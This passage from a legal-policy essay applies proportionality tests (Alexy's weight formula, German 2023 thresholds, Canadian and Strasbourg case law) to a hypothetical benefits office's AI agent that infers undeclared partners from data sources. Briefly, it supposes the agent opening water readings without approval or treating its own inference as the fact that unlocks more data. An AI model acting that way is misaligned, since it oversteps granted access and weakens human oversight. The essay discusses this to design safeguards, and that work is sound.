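Second, removing data did not reliably protect privacy. After Ganesh and colleagues removed about 80% of a set of handwritten digits, most of their methods still left enough for an attacker to match nearly every image to its original. When they also penalised distinctive features, they cut this risk by more than half at the same accuracy. The office should therefore not measure *I(m)* by counting records or sources. The grades it gave its sources earlier are less precise than a count, but they reflect what each source reveals.

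These experiments apply only partly to the office's agent, because Ganesh and colleagues reduced the data used to train a model, while the office wants to reduce the data its agent reads when handling a case. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025) describes these as separate problems that both need solving.

*SoK*, a broader survey of the field by Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), interprets necessity as the smallest amount of data that reaches "an acceptable utility threshold". Someone still has to decide what is acceptable. The survey also found no agreed way to measure usefulness or privacy, or to trade one against the other. A common privacy test has an attacker try to guess the missing data, but the result is only a lower bound on the risk, because a better attacker might succeed more often. Averages are also hard to interpret, because it is unclear whether an attacker who correctly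 guesses one attribute 80% of the time and another 20% of the time has done more or less harm than one with the opposite results.

Most research explicitly about data minimisation uses tabular and recommendation data. The survey found no method with formal guarantees for language model agents, and it lists how to choose the minimum information an agent needs for a task as an open problem.

Researchers can still narrow the choice. *Only What's Necessary* (2026), a paper on software that spots unusual events in video, compares many settings and keeps those that offer the best available combinations of privacy and usefulness. An office could likewise discard any option that is both more intrusive and less useful than another. Several options would usually remain, and the office could choose between them only by applying the tolerance.

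### Three options for the benefits office

Suppose, for illustration, that the office tests its agent with three sets of sources and projects the results to all 50,000 recipients.

| Option | Sources | Undeclared partners found | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All five | 800 | 2,450 | 24.6% |
| B | Benefit files, population register, water use | 760 | 1,960 | 27.9% |
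| C | Benefit files, population register | 500 | 980 | 33.8% |

None of these three options reaches the pass mark suggested for the suitability step, but courts require less at that step and would probably go on to compare them. The comparison would also matter in the smaller group with 20% prevalence, where all three would pass if their error rates stayed the same.

Option A passes a strict test of equal effectiveness. Option B misses 40 partners found under option A, and option C misses 300, so neither is equally effective. The office could therefore keep reading parking permits and social media posts, even though it graded the posts as its most intrusive source.

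Under the Canadian standard, B is probably preferable to A because it finds 95% as many partners without using either of those sources, which seems to achieve the aim in a real and substantial manner. C finds only 62.5% as many as A, which is harder to call substantial. The formula selects A if the tolerance is below 40 partners, B from 40 to 299, and C from 300.

The city could defend A by citing *Hutterian Brethren*, where the majority worried that wrongdoers would exploit any gap in the database. If recipients learned that the agent ignores parking permits, more of them might get away with hiding a partner, and the number of missed cases could rise above 40. The city would need evidence for this. Its aim also differs from Alberta's. A single exception would defeat Alberta's guarantee of one licence per person, but the city would still largely achieve its aim if it corrected 95% as many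 payments.

The result also depends on how the office measures usefulness. The comparison so far assumes that caseworkers can review every flag. If they have time for only 2,720 reviews, they can review all of B's flags and find 760 partners. With A, they would leave 530 flags unread and, unless they could tell which flags were most likely to be correct, would find only about 670 partners. Option B would then be both less intrusive and more effective, and A would fail even the German test.

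A small test may not show which option is better. Suppose the office tests both on the same 200 volunteers who live with a partner, and A finds 160 while B finds 152. More data can mislead an agent as well as help it, so A might have found 20 people whom B missed and missed 12 whom B found. Even if the options were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in five. Whoever defends an interference has to justify it, so an office with this result should choose B.

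The office could also avoid using the same sources for everyone. Staab and colleagues describe a hospital that first asks patients for a few basic facts and asks for more only if its model's prediction is still uncertain. The agent could start with the benefit file and the register, and open the water readings only when those two sources leave a specific doubt. If they settled 45,000 of the 50,000 cases, the agent would read the water use of 5,000 households. This would probably find fewer partners than B, because some couples don't show up in the first two sources, so the office would have to test it as a separate option.

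### Options that use no inference

The office should also compare its agent with methods that do not infer anything. The simplest is to write to all 50,000 recipients, explain the rule and ask them to confirm who lives with them. Some may not have known they had to declare a partner, or may have forgotten. Writing to everyone casts suspicion on nobody, and recipients can correct their own records.

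A letter will not persuade everyone, but the agent can still look for partners among those who do not respond. If the letter prompts 300 of the 1,000 people with an undeclared partner to come forward, and option B then finds 76% of the other 700, together they would find 832 partners, more than option A finds alone. The letter would need to prompt only 167 people for the combination to match A. This assumes that the people who respond are no easier for the agent to detect than those who do not.

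The city could respond by adding the letter to option A too, which would raise its total to 860. The combination would then pass a strict test, because it still finds 28 more partners. With a tolerance of zero, the option that uses the most data passes whenever the extra data helps at all.

Random checks find far fewer cases. If caseworkers interviewed 3,250 recipients chosen at random, they would find about 65 undeclared partners, compared with 800 if they reviewed the same number of flags from option A. But random checks treat everyone alike and may deter some people from hiding a partner. They also let the office estimate how common the problem is, which it needs to know anyway to judge its agent.

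An option without inference can be more intrusive than one with it. Choudhry recounts that in *Edwards Books*, the Sunday closing case, the judges considered exempting shopkeepers who had a sincere religious reason to close on another day. One of their objections was that officials would have had to inquire into people's beliefs. Similarly, an interview about who sleeps in a recipient's flat could distress her more than a check of her address against the register. The office should compare what people would experience under each option, including the interviews that would follow a flag from the agent.

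### Choosing what to compare

The necessity step can only compare options that somebody has put forward. An office that has already paid for an agent with five data sources could make it look necessary by comparing it with a weak alternative, such as a poster in the waiting room. This could also happen by accident. If developers spend months writing instructions for the agent with all five sources and then switch two off, the agent may do badly because its instructions no longer fit, which will make the missing data seem more valuable than it is. The developers should put similar effort into each serious option.

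The Department of Justice Canada advises governments to bring evidence of why they did not choose less intrusive and equally effective measures. Courts may also look at how other jurisdictions handle the same problem, and a government can point to its consultations with the people affected to show that it explored a range of options.

The office could follow much the same advice by asking other cities how they find undeclared partners and letting caseworkers and recipients propose options before testing begins. The options should always include a version of the agent that reads fewer sources and at least one method that does not use the agent. The supplier should not draw up the list alone, since it has an interest in selling the version that reads the most sources.

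## Weighing the benefit against the intrusion

After the necessity step, the benefits office in the invented example has three versions of its agent left. Option A uses all five sources, option B leaves out parking permits and social media posts, and option C uses only the benefit files and the population register. In the balancing step, the office has to decide whether finding undeclared partners is worth the intrusion at all.

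Judges usually take several pages to explain this decision for a single law. An office that wants limits for an agent needs a method it can apply consistently to many kinds of inference. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy proposed a formula that grades the benefit and the intrusion and divides one by the other. In its 2023 judgment on police software, the German Federal Constitutional Court instead set out in advance what an authority must show for each level of intrusion.

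### Alexy's weight formula

*On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) starts from the Law of Balancing, which holds that the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Alexy grades both the harm and the importance as light, moderate or serious. For example, the German court regarded compulsory health warnings on tobacco as a light interference with the producers' freedom to pursue their trade, whereas a ban on all tobacco products would be a serious one. Because the health risks of smoking are great, the court thought it obvious that the warnings were proportionate.

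The full formula is

*score = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)*

The quantities with a 1 belong to the right, and those with a 2 belong to the aim.

- *I* is intensity: how badly the measure harms the right, and how badly the aim would suffer without the measure. Light counts as 1, moderate as 2 and serious as 4.
- *W* is abstract weight: how important the right or the aim is in general, whatever the case. The right to life, for instance, has a higher abstract weight than general freedom of action. If the two weights are equal, they cancel out.
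- *R* is the reliability of the factual assumptions: 1 if they are certain, ½ if they are plausible, and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false.

The right prevails if the score is above 1, and the measure prevails if it is below 1. A score of exactly 1 is a tie.

For the benefits office, how much the aim would suffer without the agent depends on how many of the office's own payments would stay wrong.

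Suppose the office treats the abstract weights as equal and the facts as certain. It rates the importance of correcting payments as moderate, and the intrusion as serious for option A, moderate for B and light for C.

| Option | Intrusion | Importance of the aim | Score | Result | Score if the benefit is only plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 2 | The right prevails | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | Tie | 2 |
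| C | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | The measure prevails | 1 |

In the last column, the office is less sure of the benefit, perhaps because it tested the agent only on couples who had declared their relationship. Halving the reliability doubles every score, which rules out B and makes C a tie.

Reliability measures how sure the office is of its facts, such as whether hidden partners are as easy to find as declared ones. It is different from the agent's accuracy. Only 27.9% of option B's flags are correct, but if good tests show that B wrongly flags 1,960 people, the office knows this with some confidence and should count those people when it grades the intrusion. Alexy adds a second rule that the heavier the interference, the more certain its factual basis must be. Choudhry asks who bears the risk of factual uncertainty, and this rule suggests that the authority does, and that it has to meet a higher standard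 as the intrusion grows.

Alexy leaves ties to the discretion of others, above all the legislature. A benefits office is not an elected legislature and has to justify its intrusions, so it should treat a tie as a failure. Option B therefore fails even with good evidence.

### How far the grades decide the outcome

Changing only the grade for the aim can change every result. If the office considered wrong payments a light problem, the scores would be 4, 2 and 1, and no option would pass. If it considered them a serious problem, the scores would be 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so B and C would pass and A would tie. An official who knows which result the mayor wants could get it by adjusting that one grade.

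The result also depends on the numbers assigned to the grades. Under Alexy's values of 1, 2 and 4, a moderate intrusion that serves a seriously important aim on merely plausible evidence scores 2 ÷ (4 × ½) = 1, a tie. If the grades counted as 1, 2 and 3, it would score 2 ÷ (3 × ½) = 1.33, and the right would prevail. Alexy prefers doubling because he thinks the power of a right grows faster than the intensity of the interference. That is a reason for a steep scale, but not for doubling in particular.

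Alexy also describes a version that splits each of the three grades into three, giving nine grades with values from 1 to 256. The office could use it to break option B's tie in either direction by calling the intrusion "upper moderate" or "lower moderate". Alexy warns against dividing the grades further because nobody could say what a "seriously slightly moderate" interference is.

The formula also lacks a separate term for the number of people affected. Checking one recipient's address is a light intrusion, but checking 50,000 may not be. German judges treat an interference as more serious if it affects many people, so the office has to account for that number when it grades the intrusion.

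The legal scholar Riehm argues that Alexy does not form his scale transparently. Alexy concedes part of this. He describes the numbers as an illustration of judgements that need their own justification, and he accepts that lawyers sometimes cannot even tell a light interference from a serious one. Critics also doubt that anyone can derive the abstract weights. García-Yzaguirre's *Abstract Weight Revisited* defends them as a priority between principles that does not depend on the facts of the case but can be overridden. The office can avoid this dispute by setting the weights equal, though that is also a judgement.

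Despite these weaknesses, the formula settles some cases. If the abstract weights are equal and the intrusion is certain, there are 27 combinations of the two intensities and the reliability of the benefit, of which the right prevails in 17, the measure prevails in 4, and 6 are ties. The measure never prevails when the evidence for the benefit is in the lowest class, so an office that has not tested its agent does not need to continue the analysis.

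The formula also helps to uncover unstated judgements. In 1994 the German court upheld a ban on cannabis, although it found the legislature's factual assumptions only plausible. Even if the dangers of cannabis were serious (4), merely plausible evidence (½) would reduce the aim's side to 4 × ½ = 2. The court must therefore have considered the interference with liberty moderate at most. Similarly, if the evidence for option A were only plausible, the aim would need an importance of 8 just to tie, but the highest of the three grades is 4.

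### Whether rights and benefits share a scale

Some critics reject this weighing altogether because they think rights and public benefits have no common measure. The constitutional scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis made this argument in *Proportionality: An assault on human rights?* (2009), objecting that balancing presents moral questions as if they were measurements. In *The Negotiable Constitution* (2009), Grégoire Webber argued that legislatures should work out what a right covers, instead of leaving judges to weigh it against other interests afterwards.

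Francisco Urbina's *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing* (2017) argues that defenders of balancing must treat it either as a kind of measurement, for which there is no common unit, or as open-ended moral reasoning, which gives judges very little legal guidance.

The benefits office can count wrong payments in euros, but no sum of euros corresponds to the intrusion of having an official work out who sleeps in a claimant's flat. Rating both "moderate" does not show that they are equal, because they have no common unit.

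Alexy replies that judges compare how important each thing is from the point of view of the constitution, not the things themselves, and that this shared point of view and a rough scale are enough. His main example is a case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A regional court awarded him 12,000 marks in damages, which the Federal Constitutional Court considered a serious interference with free expression. The Court rejected damages for the first insult because it was part of a running joke about people's names and so, in the Court's view, did moderate harm at most. It accepted damages for the second, which it considered a serious violation because it humiliated a disabled man. People can dispute these grades, but the Court gave reasons for them.

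Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, offers a different common measure in *Proportionality* (2012), the social importance of the gain and of the harm, both measured at the margin. The office then has to compare only what changes between one option and the next, which is easier than comparing public money with privacy in general. Moving from option B to option A would find 40 more partners, but it would also wrongly flag 490 more people and open two more sources, including the most intrusive one. Most people could reject that trade without a common unit.

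In a 2012 reply to Tsakyrakis, Matthias Klatt and Moritz Meister argue that a comparison requires only a ranking, not a common unit. For example, most people would agree that a library should not read someone's diary to recover a small fine, even though nobody can measure the intrusion and the fine in the same unit.

These replies are convincing when one side clearly outweighs the other, but they do less to justify the arithmetic. A ranking can show that a serious intrusion is worse than a moderate one, but not that it is exactly twice as bad, or that halving the reliability of the evidence should cancel out exactly one grade. The formula is therefore least trustworthy when the score is near 1, as it is for option B.

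An experiment suggests that the result depends partly on who does the weighing. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mordechai Kremnitzer and Sharon Alon asked Israeli legal experts to judge the proportionality of hypothetical counter-terrorism measures, and varied the facts of the cases. The facts influenced the experts' judgements, but so did their ideological preferences. Counter-terrorism is an unusually divisive subject in Israel, and people may disagree less about water readings. The office could still ask several people with different views to grade each option separately before anyone calculates a score. If they disagree by a whole grade, the office should not rely on the result.

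### The German thresholds

In 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court instead set minimum conditions for whole classes of data analysis, so much of the weighing is done before a particular case arises. The conditions become stricter as the interference becomes more serious.

| Interference | What the authority needs |
|---|---|
| Serious | An identifiable danger and a particularly weighty interest |
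| Less serious | An identifiable danger and an interest of at least considerable weight, or a particularly weighty interest with a weaker factual basis |
| No more insight than staff could realistically gain by hand | Purpose limitation may be enough |

Particularly weighty interests include life, physical safety, liberty, the security of the state, and infrastructure vital to society. An identifiable danger requires specific facts that suggest what kind of incident might occur within a foreseeable time and who is involved, so that the police can aim the measure largely at those people. General experience alone is not enough.

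Staff can work with such conditions. When the Court found Hesse's police law unconstitutional, it let the police keep using their software for a transitional period. To use it, they needed specific facts supporting a suspicion that someone had committed a particularly serious crime, and they had to expect similar crimes that would endanger people's lives or safety, or the security of the state. They had to confirm both in writing for each case.

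The thresholds were written for the police, so the benefits office can use them only by analogy. Correct benefit payments are not among the particularly weighty interests, so the thresholds rule out option A however many partners it finds. Under Alexy's formula, by contrast, a higher grade for the aim could bring A up to a tie.

If option B is a less serious interference, the office needs specific facts about a recipient before it opens her water readings. It has no such facts about most of the 50,000, though it might about a recipient who sent in a lease with a second name on it. The office would also have to show that the interest at stake has considerable weight. For the police, preventing considerable crimes meets that standard. Deliberate fraud over several years might be comparable, but a forgotten form would not be.

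Option C could come under the last row if the agent only compares addresses. At three minutes per recipient, one clerk could check all 50,000 in about a year and a half. If the agent also searches each file for hints of a relationship, and that would take a clerk twenty minutes per file, the job would take one clerk ten years. It is then doubtful that the office could realistically have done it by hand.

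This comparison with manual work may become less useful over time. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, argues that automated analysis needs limits based on human rights because human limits are becoming obsolete. She criticises bills that would extend such analysis to Germany's federal police because they do not address the risk that officers will search an entire store of data for one item. The benefits office could fix the basis for comparison in advance, for example as the work its present staff could do in a year without an AI agent. Otherwise, each new tool could expand what the office considers realistic.

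Another weakness is that software can produce the facts that a threshold requires. *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Niedersächsischen Polizei- und Ordnungsbehördengesetzes* (Pfeffer, 2026), an opinion on a police bill in Lower Saxony, argues that automated analysis undermines existing thresholds without formally lowering them. Lawmakers designed those thresholds for officers who could connect only so many facts, but software can generate suspicions almost instantly. In the example, the agent might conclude from a benefit file that a recipient probably has a partner, then treat that conclusion as the fact that allows it to open her water readings. The office should require a fact that a caseworker can check without the agent, such as the lease.

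The thresholds still require judgement, since someone has to decide whether an interference is serious. Brodowski (2024) notes in *The German Federal Constitutional Court's 2023 Judgment on Automated Data Analysis* that the Court's balancing test is ambiguous. But an official who wants a particular result has fewer grades to adjust under the thresholds than under Alexy's formula.

### Whether a language-model agent is self-learning

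A German legislature may allow data analysis below the threshold of an identifiable danger only if the law narrowly restricts the data and methods and explicitly excludes self-learning systems. Above the threshold, the police may use such systems with special safeguards. The police may therefore use an agent below the threshold only if it is not classified as a self-learning system.

The office had reason to treat its agent as self-learning when assessing how serious the interference was, because the agent chooses its own clues even though the model's parameters are fixed. A narrow reading of the EU passenger data ruling that the German judges cite would support a supplier who disagreed, at least if the agent had no memory of earlier cases.

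But the German court's description is broader. It contrasts self-learning systems with software whose functions are "rigidly programmed", and no one programs a language model to treat doubled water use as a sign of a partner. Many agents also keep notes from earlier cases, so their behaviour can change even if the model does not.

The Court may soon have to clarify the rule, because Hesse lifted restrictions on AI in its police law in December 2024 and a case about the revised law is pending. Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) advise the Court on behalf of a German hacker association in *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*. They argue that today's language models cannot meet the new law's requirement for reliable methods that are largely free of errors and discrimination, because the models make too many mistakes and their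 results are hard to reproduce and trace. They add that updates or further training can change how a system weighs and links data, so nobody can reconstruct its earlier results.

Some language models have become much more accurate, so the point about errors may weaken, but the concerns about reproducing and tracing results do not depend on accuracy alone. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, considers the constitutional limits on AI in security law largely unsettled. A ban seems unlikely. According to Bäuerle, the Court asked for better laws in 2023, as it had in almost three dozen earlier decisions on the data powers of security authorities, and did not reject the technology.

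Until the Court decides, the benefits office should assume that its agent is self-learning. This hardly restricts the office's work, because the work below the threshold is mainly comparing records. A conventional program can compare 50,000 addresses, and the office can keep the agent for cases where it already has specific facts.

### How Strasbourg weighs

Judges at the European Court of Human Rights discuss the circumstances of each case together, without a formula or fixed thresholds. Two judgments give some idea of what matters most to them.

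*Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019) concerned a police database on "domestic extremism" that recorded a peace activist's attendance at demonstrations. The activist, John Catt, had no criminal record and was in his nineties by the time of the judgment. The Court accepted that the police had a reason to collect the data, since some of the protests had involved violence and disorder, but found no comparable reason to keep it indefinitely. The data revealed his political opinions, which deserve stronger protection, and the police had no firm time limit for deleting the entries.

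The British government argued that reviewing and editing the records would be too burdensome. The judges replied that a state may not build a database that is hard to edit and then use that difficulty as an excuse for keeping the data. Under the same reasoning, a benefits office could not justify keeping old inferences by arguing that they are scattered through its agent's notes.

The UK Supreme Court had earlier decided the same case in favour of the police by four to one. Lord Sumption, who wrote the leading opinion, regarded the intrusion as minor. The two courts disagreed mainly about how serious it was to keep this kind of information, and that sort of disagreement also decides the result under Alexy's formula.

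*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) was an easier case. A man travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted protester. The police found pictures of this on Telegram, used facial recognition to identify him and apparently used it again to find him in the metro a few days later. A court fined him for not giving advance notice of his demonstration. The Strasbourg judges considered facial recognition highly intrusive, particularly when police use it live, and required a correspondingly strong justification. The offence was minor, and the protest was peaceful and endangered nobody. In Alexy's terms, this would be a serious intrusion for a light aim, with a score of 4.

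The method in *Glukhin* resembles option A, because the police started from public posts and used other data to identify and locate someone. But both cases concerned political protest, which the Court protects especially strongly. *Le Marrec*, the case about a French welfare authority, suggests that the Court would give a benefits office more leeway, at least if the data is less revealing.

### The core of private life

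German law also protects a core of private life that no public interest can outweigh. In its 2016 judgment on federal police powers, the Constitutional Court said this core includes the expression of innermost feelings and sexuality, and confidential conversations with the people one trusts most. It does not include discussions of specific crimes, even between spouses. The police must avoid collecting core information as far as they can. For especially intrusive measures, an independent body must also screen the results before investigators see them. Investigators may not use any core information that gets through, and must delete it immediately.

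The formula cannot represent such a rule because a sufficiently important aim could still produce a tie, however high the grade for the core. The office therefore has to exclude core information before calculating.

Large collections of data can contain such information even if nobody is looking for it. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF, 2026) warns that searching the internet for matching faces could reach the core, since the results may include dating profiles and intimate pictures that people never agreed to publish. Kurz and colleagues make a similar point about Hesse, where the police may analyse data from seized items.

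The judges developed this protection for surveillance, and it is less clear how it applies to inferences. None of the benefits office's records contains an intimate conversation, but an agent might combine several of them and conclude that a recipient is having an affair. The same limit should probably apply, because protecting what she tells a friend about the affair would make little sense if an agent were free to infer it.

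A recipient's feelings for her partner and their sex life are part of the core, but the fact that they live together is not in itself, because the office may ask her about it. The office can keep the agent away from sources likely to reveal anything in the core, especially private messages. It cannot rely on the agent to recognise and discard such information afterwards, because by then the agent has already drawn the inference.

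### Using both methods together

The office could use the thresholds to decide whose data the agent may analyse, and the formula as a second check. Suppose it has specific facts about 2,000 recipients, such as an unexplained name on a lease, and 20% of these recipients have an undeclared partner. If option B's error rates stay the same, the agent would find 304 of the 400 undeclared partners and wrongly flag 64 people, compared with 1,960 when it searched everyone.

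These recipients meet the requirement of specific facts. The agent would also read the water use of only 2,000 households instead of 50,000, which is a good reason to call the intrusion "lower moderate" on Alexy's nine-grade scale. A lower moderate intrusion counts as 8 and an ordinary moderate aim as 16, so the score is 8/16, or 0.5, and the measure passes.

The inference passes only if the office is sure of the benefit. If the evidence is only plausible, the score rises to 1, and a tie should be decided in the recipients' favor. The error rates come from volunteers, who may differ from people with an unexplained name on their lease. The office could first have caseworkers interview a random sample of the 2,000 and compare the answers with what the agent would have concluded.

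## Authorising, recording and checking inferences

Even if the interviews confirm the error rates, so that using option B on the 2,000 recipients passes the balancing step, the benefits office could still lose in court. German and Canadian judges and the European Court of Human Rights also ask what law allowed a measure, who authorised it and who can check it, and a measure can fail on these questions alone.

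### Permission from someone independent

In 1982, Canadian competition investigators searched the offices of the *Edmonton Journal* under an authorisation that covered the newspaper's premises and anywhere else in Canada. The head of the investigation branch had issued it, and a member of the Restrictive Trade Practices Commission had certified it, as the law required. In *Hunter v Southam* (1984), the Supreme Court of Canada held that this law breached section 8 of the Charter.

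The Court held that officials must get authorisation before a search where feasible. The person who authorises it must be neutral but need not be a judge. The commission's members were not neutral because the commission also had investigative powers. The law also set no proper standard for granting authorisation. The Court required reasonable grounds, stated under oath, to believe that someone had committed an offence and that the search would find evidence of it. It refused to save the law by reading the missing safeguards into it because writing them was Parliament's job.

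Canadian courts relax these demands for administrative inspections, so a benefits office might not need a warrant. It still has good reason to want a neutral reviewer, because a fraud manager whose results depend on the number of partners found would be a poor judge of whether the agent should look for another one. The office could give the review to a lawyer elsewhere in the city administration.

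Authorisation achieves little if officials can bypass it, as they could in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Russian law required a court order for phone tapping, but the security service had equipment that gave it direct access to all mobile calls, and it did not have to show the order to the phone company. The rules prohibited the equipment from logging interceptions, so supervisors could not discover unauthorised ones. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 8, although the editor who brought the case could not show that anyone had tapped his phone.

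An agent with a permanent login to all five sources has similar access. Even if the office's rules require approval before the agent opens the water readings, nothing stops it from opening them without it. The login should work only after the reviewer has agreed, and the agent should have no access to the log.

### Checks at each stage

*Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021) is one of the bulk interception judgments that require safeguards at every stage. The Strasbourg judges identified four stages: an agency intercepts communications and stores them briefly, applies search terms, has analysts read the selected material, and keeps or shares the results. The judges considered the intrusion more serious at each stage, so the safeguards must become stronger too.

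The British system had three gaps. A government minister, rather than an independent body, authorised the warrants, the applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and analysts could use terms linked to an identifiable person, such as an email address, without prior internal approval. The Court thought well of Britain's independent commissioner and of the tribunal that heard complaints, but it still found a breach because good supervision afterwards did not make up for the gaps at the start.

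The benefits office cannot have a reviewer approve every search, since an agent may run dozens per case. It can instead require approval when the intrusion increases, such as before the agent opens the water readings or searches for someone other than the recipient by name. At ten minutes per case, one reviewer could approve 2,000 cases in about ten weeks. Approving all 50,000 would take about five years, which gives the office another reason to start from specific facts.

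### What the German court required in 2023

In its judgment on police software, the Federal Constitutional Court held that if a law lets the police analyse data before there is an identifiable danger, the legislature itself must set the basic limits on the types of data and the methods. The legislature may leave technical details to the authorities, who must then publish the criteria they apply. The Court left open whether the legislature has the same duty when the law requires an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest.

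The Court wanted publication because people seldom learn that the police have analysed their data. They therefore seldom sue, so judges get few chances to clarify a vague law case by case.

The Court also considered it essential that the police explain in writing, for each analysis, why they are using particular datasets to prevent particular crimes. Without such reasons, data protection officers would have little to check. Because the police may run thousands of analyses, the Court allowed independent and in-house officers to share the work and to check cases at random. It added that the state may have to monitor how well complex software performs over time. It did not decide whether Hesse and Hamburg met these standards, because that part of the complaints was inadmissible.

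Random checks are good at finding common problems but less reliable for rare ones. Suppose an auditor reads 100 of the benefits office's 2,000 records. If 5% of the 2,000 lack a proper reason, the chance of finding at least one is above 99%. If only 1% do, the chance falls to about 64%. The auditor should therefore also read every record in which the agent opened a highly intrusive source or the office reduced someone's payment.

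### Two systems that failed

The Dutch government's SyRI system was very similar to the invented example. It combined public bodies' data about people's work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits, and used a risk model to select people for possible fraud investigation. Authorities used it in particular neighbourhoods. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

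The Dutch judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But the government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the people affected nor the court could check how the system reached its results. The law did not require officials to notify each person whose data they processed, and no independent body had to review a project in advance. The court therefore found the legislation insufficiently transparent and verifiable.

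The government had argued that people could adapt their behaviour if they knew how the model worked. The benefits office could reasonably make the same argument about water use. But it could publish the sources, the types of conclusion the agent may report and the error rates without revealing how large an increase in water use attracts attention. It could give the rest, including that threshold, to an independent auditor.

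In Canada, the problem arose after officials had lawfully collected the data. From 2006, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service kept "associated data" about communications it had intercepted under warrants, such as who had contacted whom and when, and analysed it in a special centre. Some of the data concerned people who posed no threat. In 2016, the Federal Court held that the Service had no legal power to keep data unrelated to threats, however useful the analysis was (2016 FC 1105). The law let the Service collect information only as far as strictly necessary, and the Court applied the same limit to retention.

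For about ten years, the Service did not properly inform the judges who issued its warrants about the programme. The judges learned of it from a report by the committee that reviewed the Service, and the Court found that the Service had breached its duty of candour. A city lawyer who approves an agent's access to water readings likewise needs to know whether the agent will keep them in its notes and use them in other cases. Otherwise the lawyer is approving something different from what the agent will do.

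### German laws since 2023

German legislatures responded to the 2023 judgment with what Bäuerle calls a wave of new legislation, which extended well beyond the two states involved in the case. Baden-Württemberg's government, for example, drafted the *Gesetz zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse und zur Änderung weiterer polizeirechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025) to give its police a legal basis for combining separate datasets in one searchable platform. By September 2026, constitutional complaints were pending against two of the new laws.

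The federal government has proposed three bills to give its own police similar powers. Two cover the federal police authorities. The third, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung*, would let investigators analyse data across criminal proceedings. According to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026), parliament first debated the bills on 8 July 2026. They were still in committee on 21 September, when experts gave evidence. Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) reports that both chambers approved new powers for the Federal Police on 25 September, but under a separate law.

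The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), the main bill on data analysis, would let the Federal Criminal Police Office merge and analyse data if specific facts support the suspicion of a serious crime, or suggest that a particular person will commit one within a foreseeable time. This threshold is close to the one the Constitutional Court set. The bill would also prohibit a direct connection to internet services, require specially trained staff, and make the office log each processing step and the person it is targeting. No decision that seriously affects someone could be based on the automated analysis alone.

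The rules on authorisation are weaker. The office's president, a deputy or an employee qualified to serve as a judge can order an analysis, so the office approves its own measures. The same bill normally requires a court order before the office can ask a body outside the EU to run a face search for it. The section on data analysis does not require written reasons or published criteria, so any such duty would have to come from other provisions. That section also has no deletion rule, while the section on face searches requires the office to delete data without delay unless the data provides a lead.

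*Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* (Brüning, 2026) includes among its main objections to the criminal procedure bill that it requires no court order and sets thresholds too low. The lack of a court order may not defeat the bill, because the Constitutional Court did not list one among its oversight requirements in 2023. Rohrbach also thinks the federal proposals leave important questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered. In April, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026) had already called the interior ministry's earlier drafts largely unconstitutional.

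*Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (Köver, 2026) reports that Martina Link, vice-president of the Federal Criminal Police Office, told the September hearing on the bills that the powers were up to date and welcomed their technology-neutral wording. Such wording keeps a law from becoming obsolete with each new product, but it does little to limit the methods the police may use. Almost all the other experts wanted changes, and some wanted parliament to drop the proposals altogether. The legal scholar Markus Löffelmann said that the rules on data analysis still needed fundamental work, and that data analysis was probably the most powerful instrument lawmakers had had to decide on in 25 years.

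Two other criticisms concern how the software affects checks on an authority. *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates* (Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff, 2026) argues that efficient software can remove bureaucratic friction that serves as a control. A clerk who needs parking records from another department must explain the request, and the department can refuse. An agent with a login can retrieve the records without explaining why or giving the department a chance to refuse. *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht* (Nicklas, 2026) argues that parliament cannot hold the government to account if it does not know how authorities use such software. A city council would have the same difficulty overseeing the benefits office.

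### Written forms of the test

Several organisations have turned proportionality into written questions. The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2019 guidelines for legislators follow the legal test most closely.

Two British documents are closer to daily practice. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023), a report for the Alan Turing Institute, develops a framework for security agencies and police analysing data they already hold. The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), by a technology panel that advises Britain's surveillance commissioner, builds on that framework and is meant to show whether an AI model is the right tool for a task. The panel stresses that the aid is not the legal test and does not represent the commissioner's policy.

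| Form | What it asks about | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| EDPS guidelines | Whether a proposed law is necessary, how important its aim is, how serious the interference is, and whether the two are in fair balance | European case law |
| Turing framework | Six factors: datasets, results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources | Legal literature, and interviews and focus groups with 14 participants |
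| Technology panel's aid | Four stages: the concept, development, operation, and use of the results | The Turing framework, with additions |

There appears to be no published evaluation of whether officials who use any of these forms make better decisions. Janjeva and colleagues tried three fictitious scenarios on participants while developing the framework, but they acknowledge that the sample was small and included few people without practical experience. An evaluation could give two groups of caseworkers the same files but only one group the form, then have independent lawyers assess the decisions without knowing which group made them.

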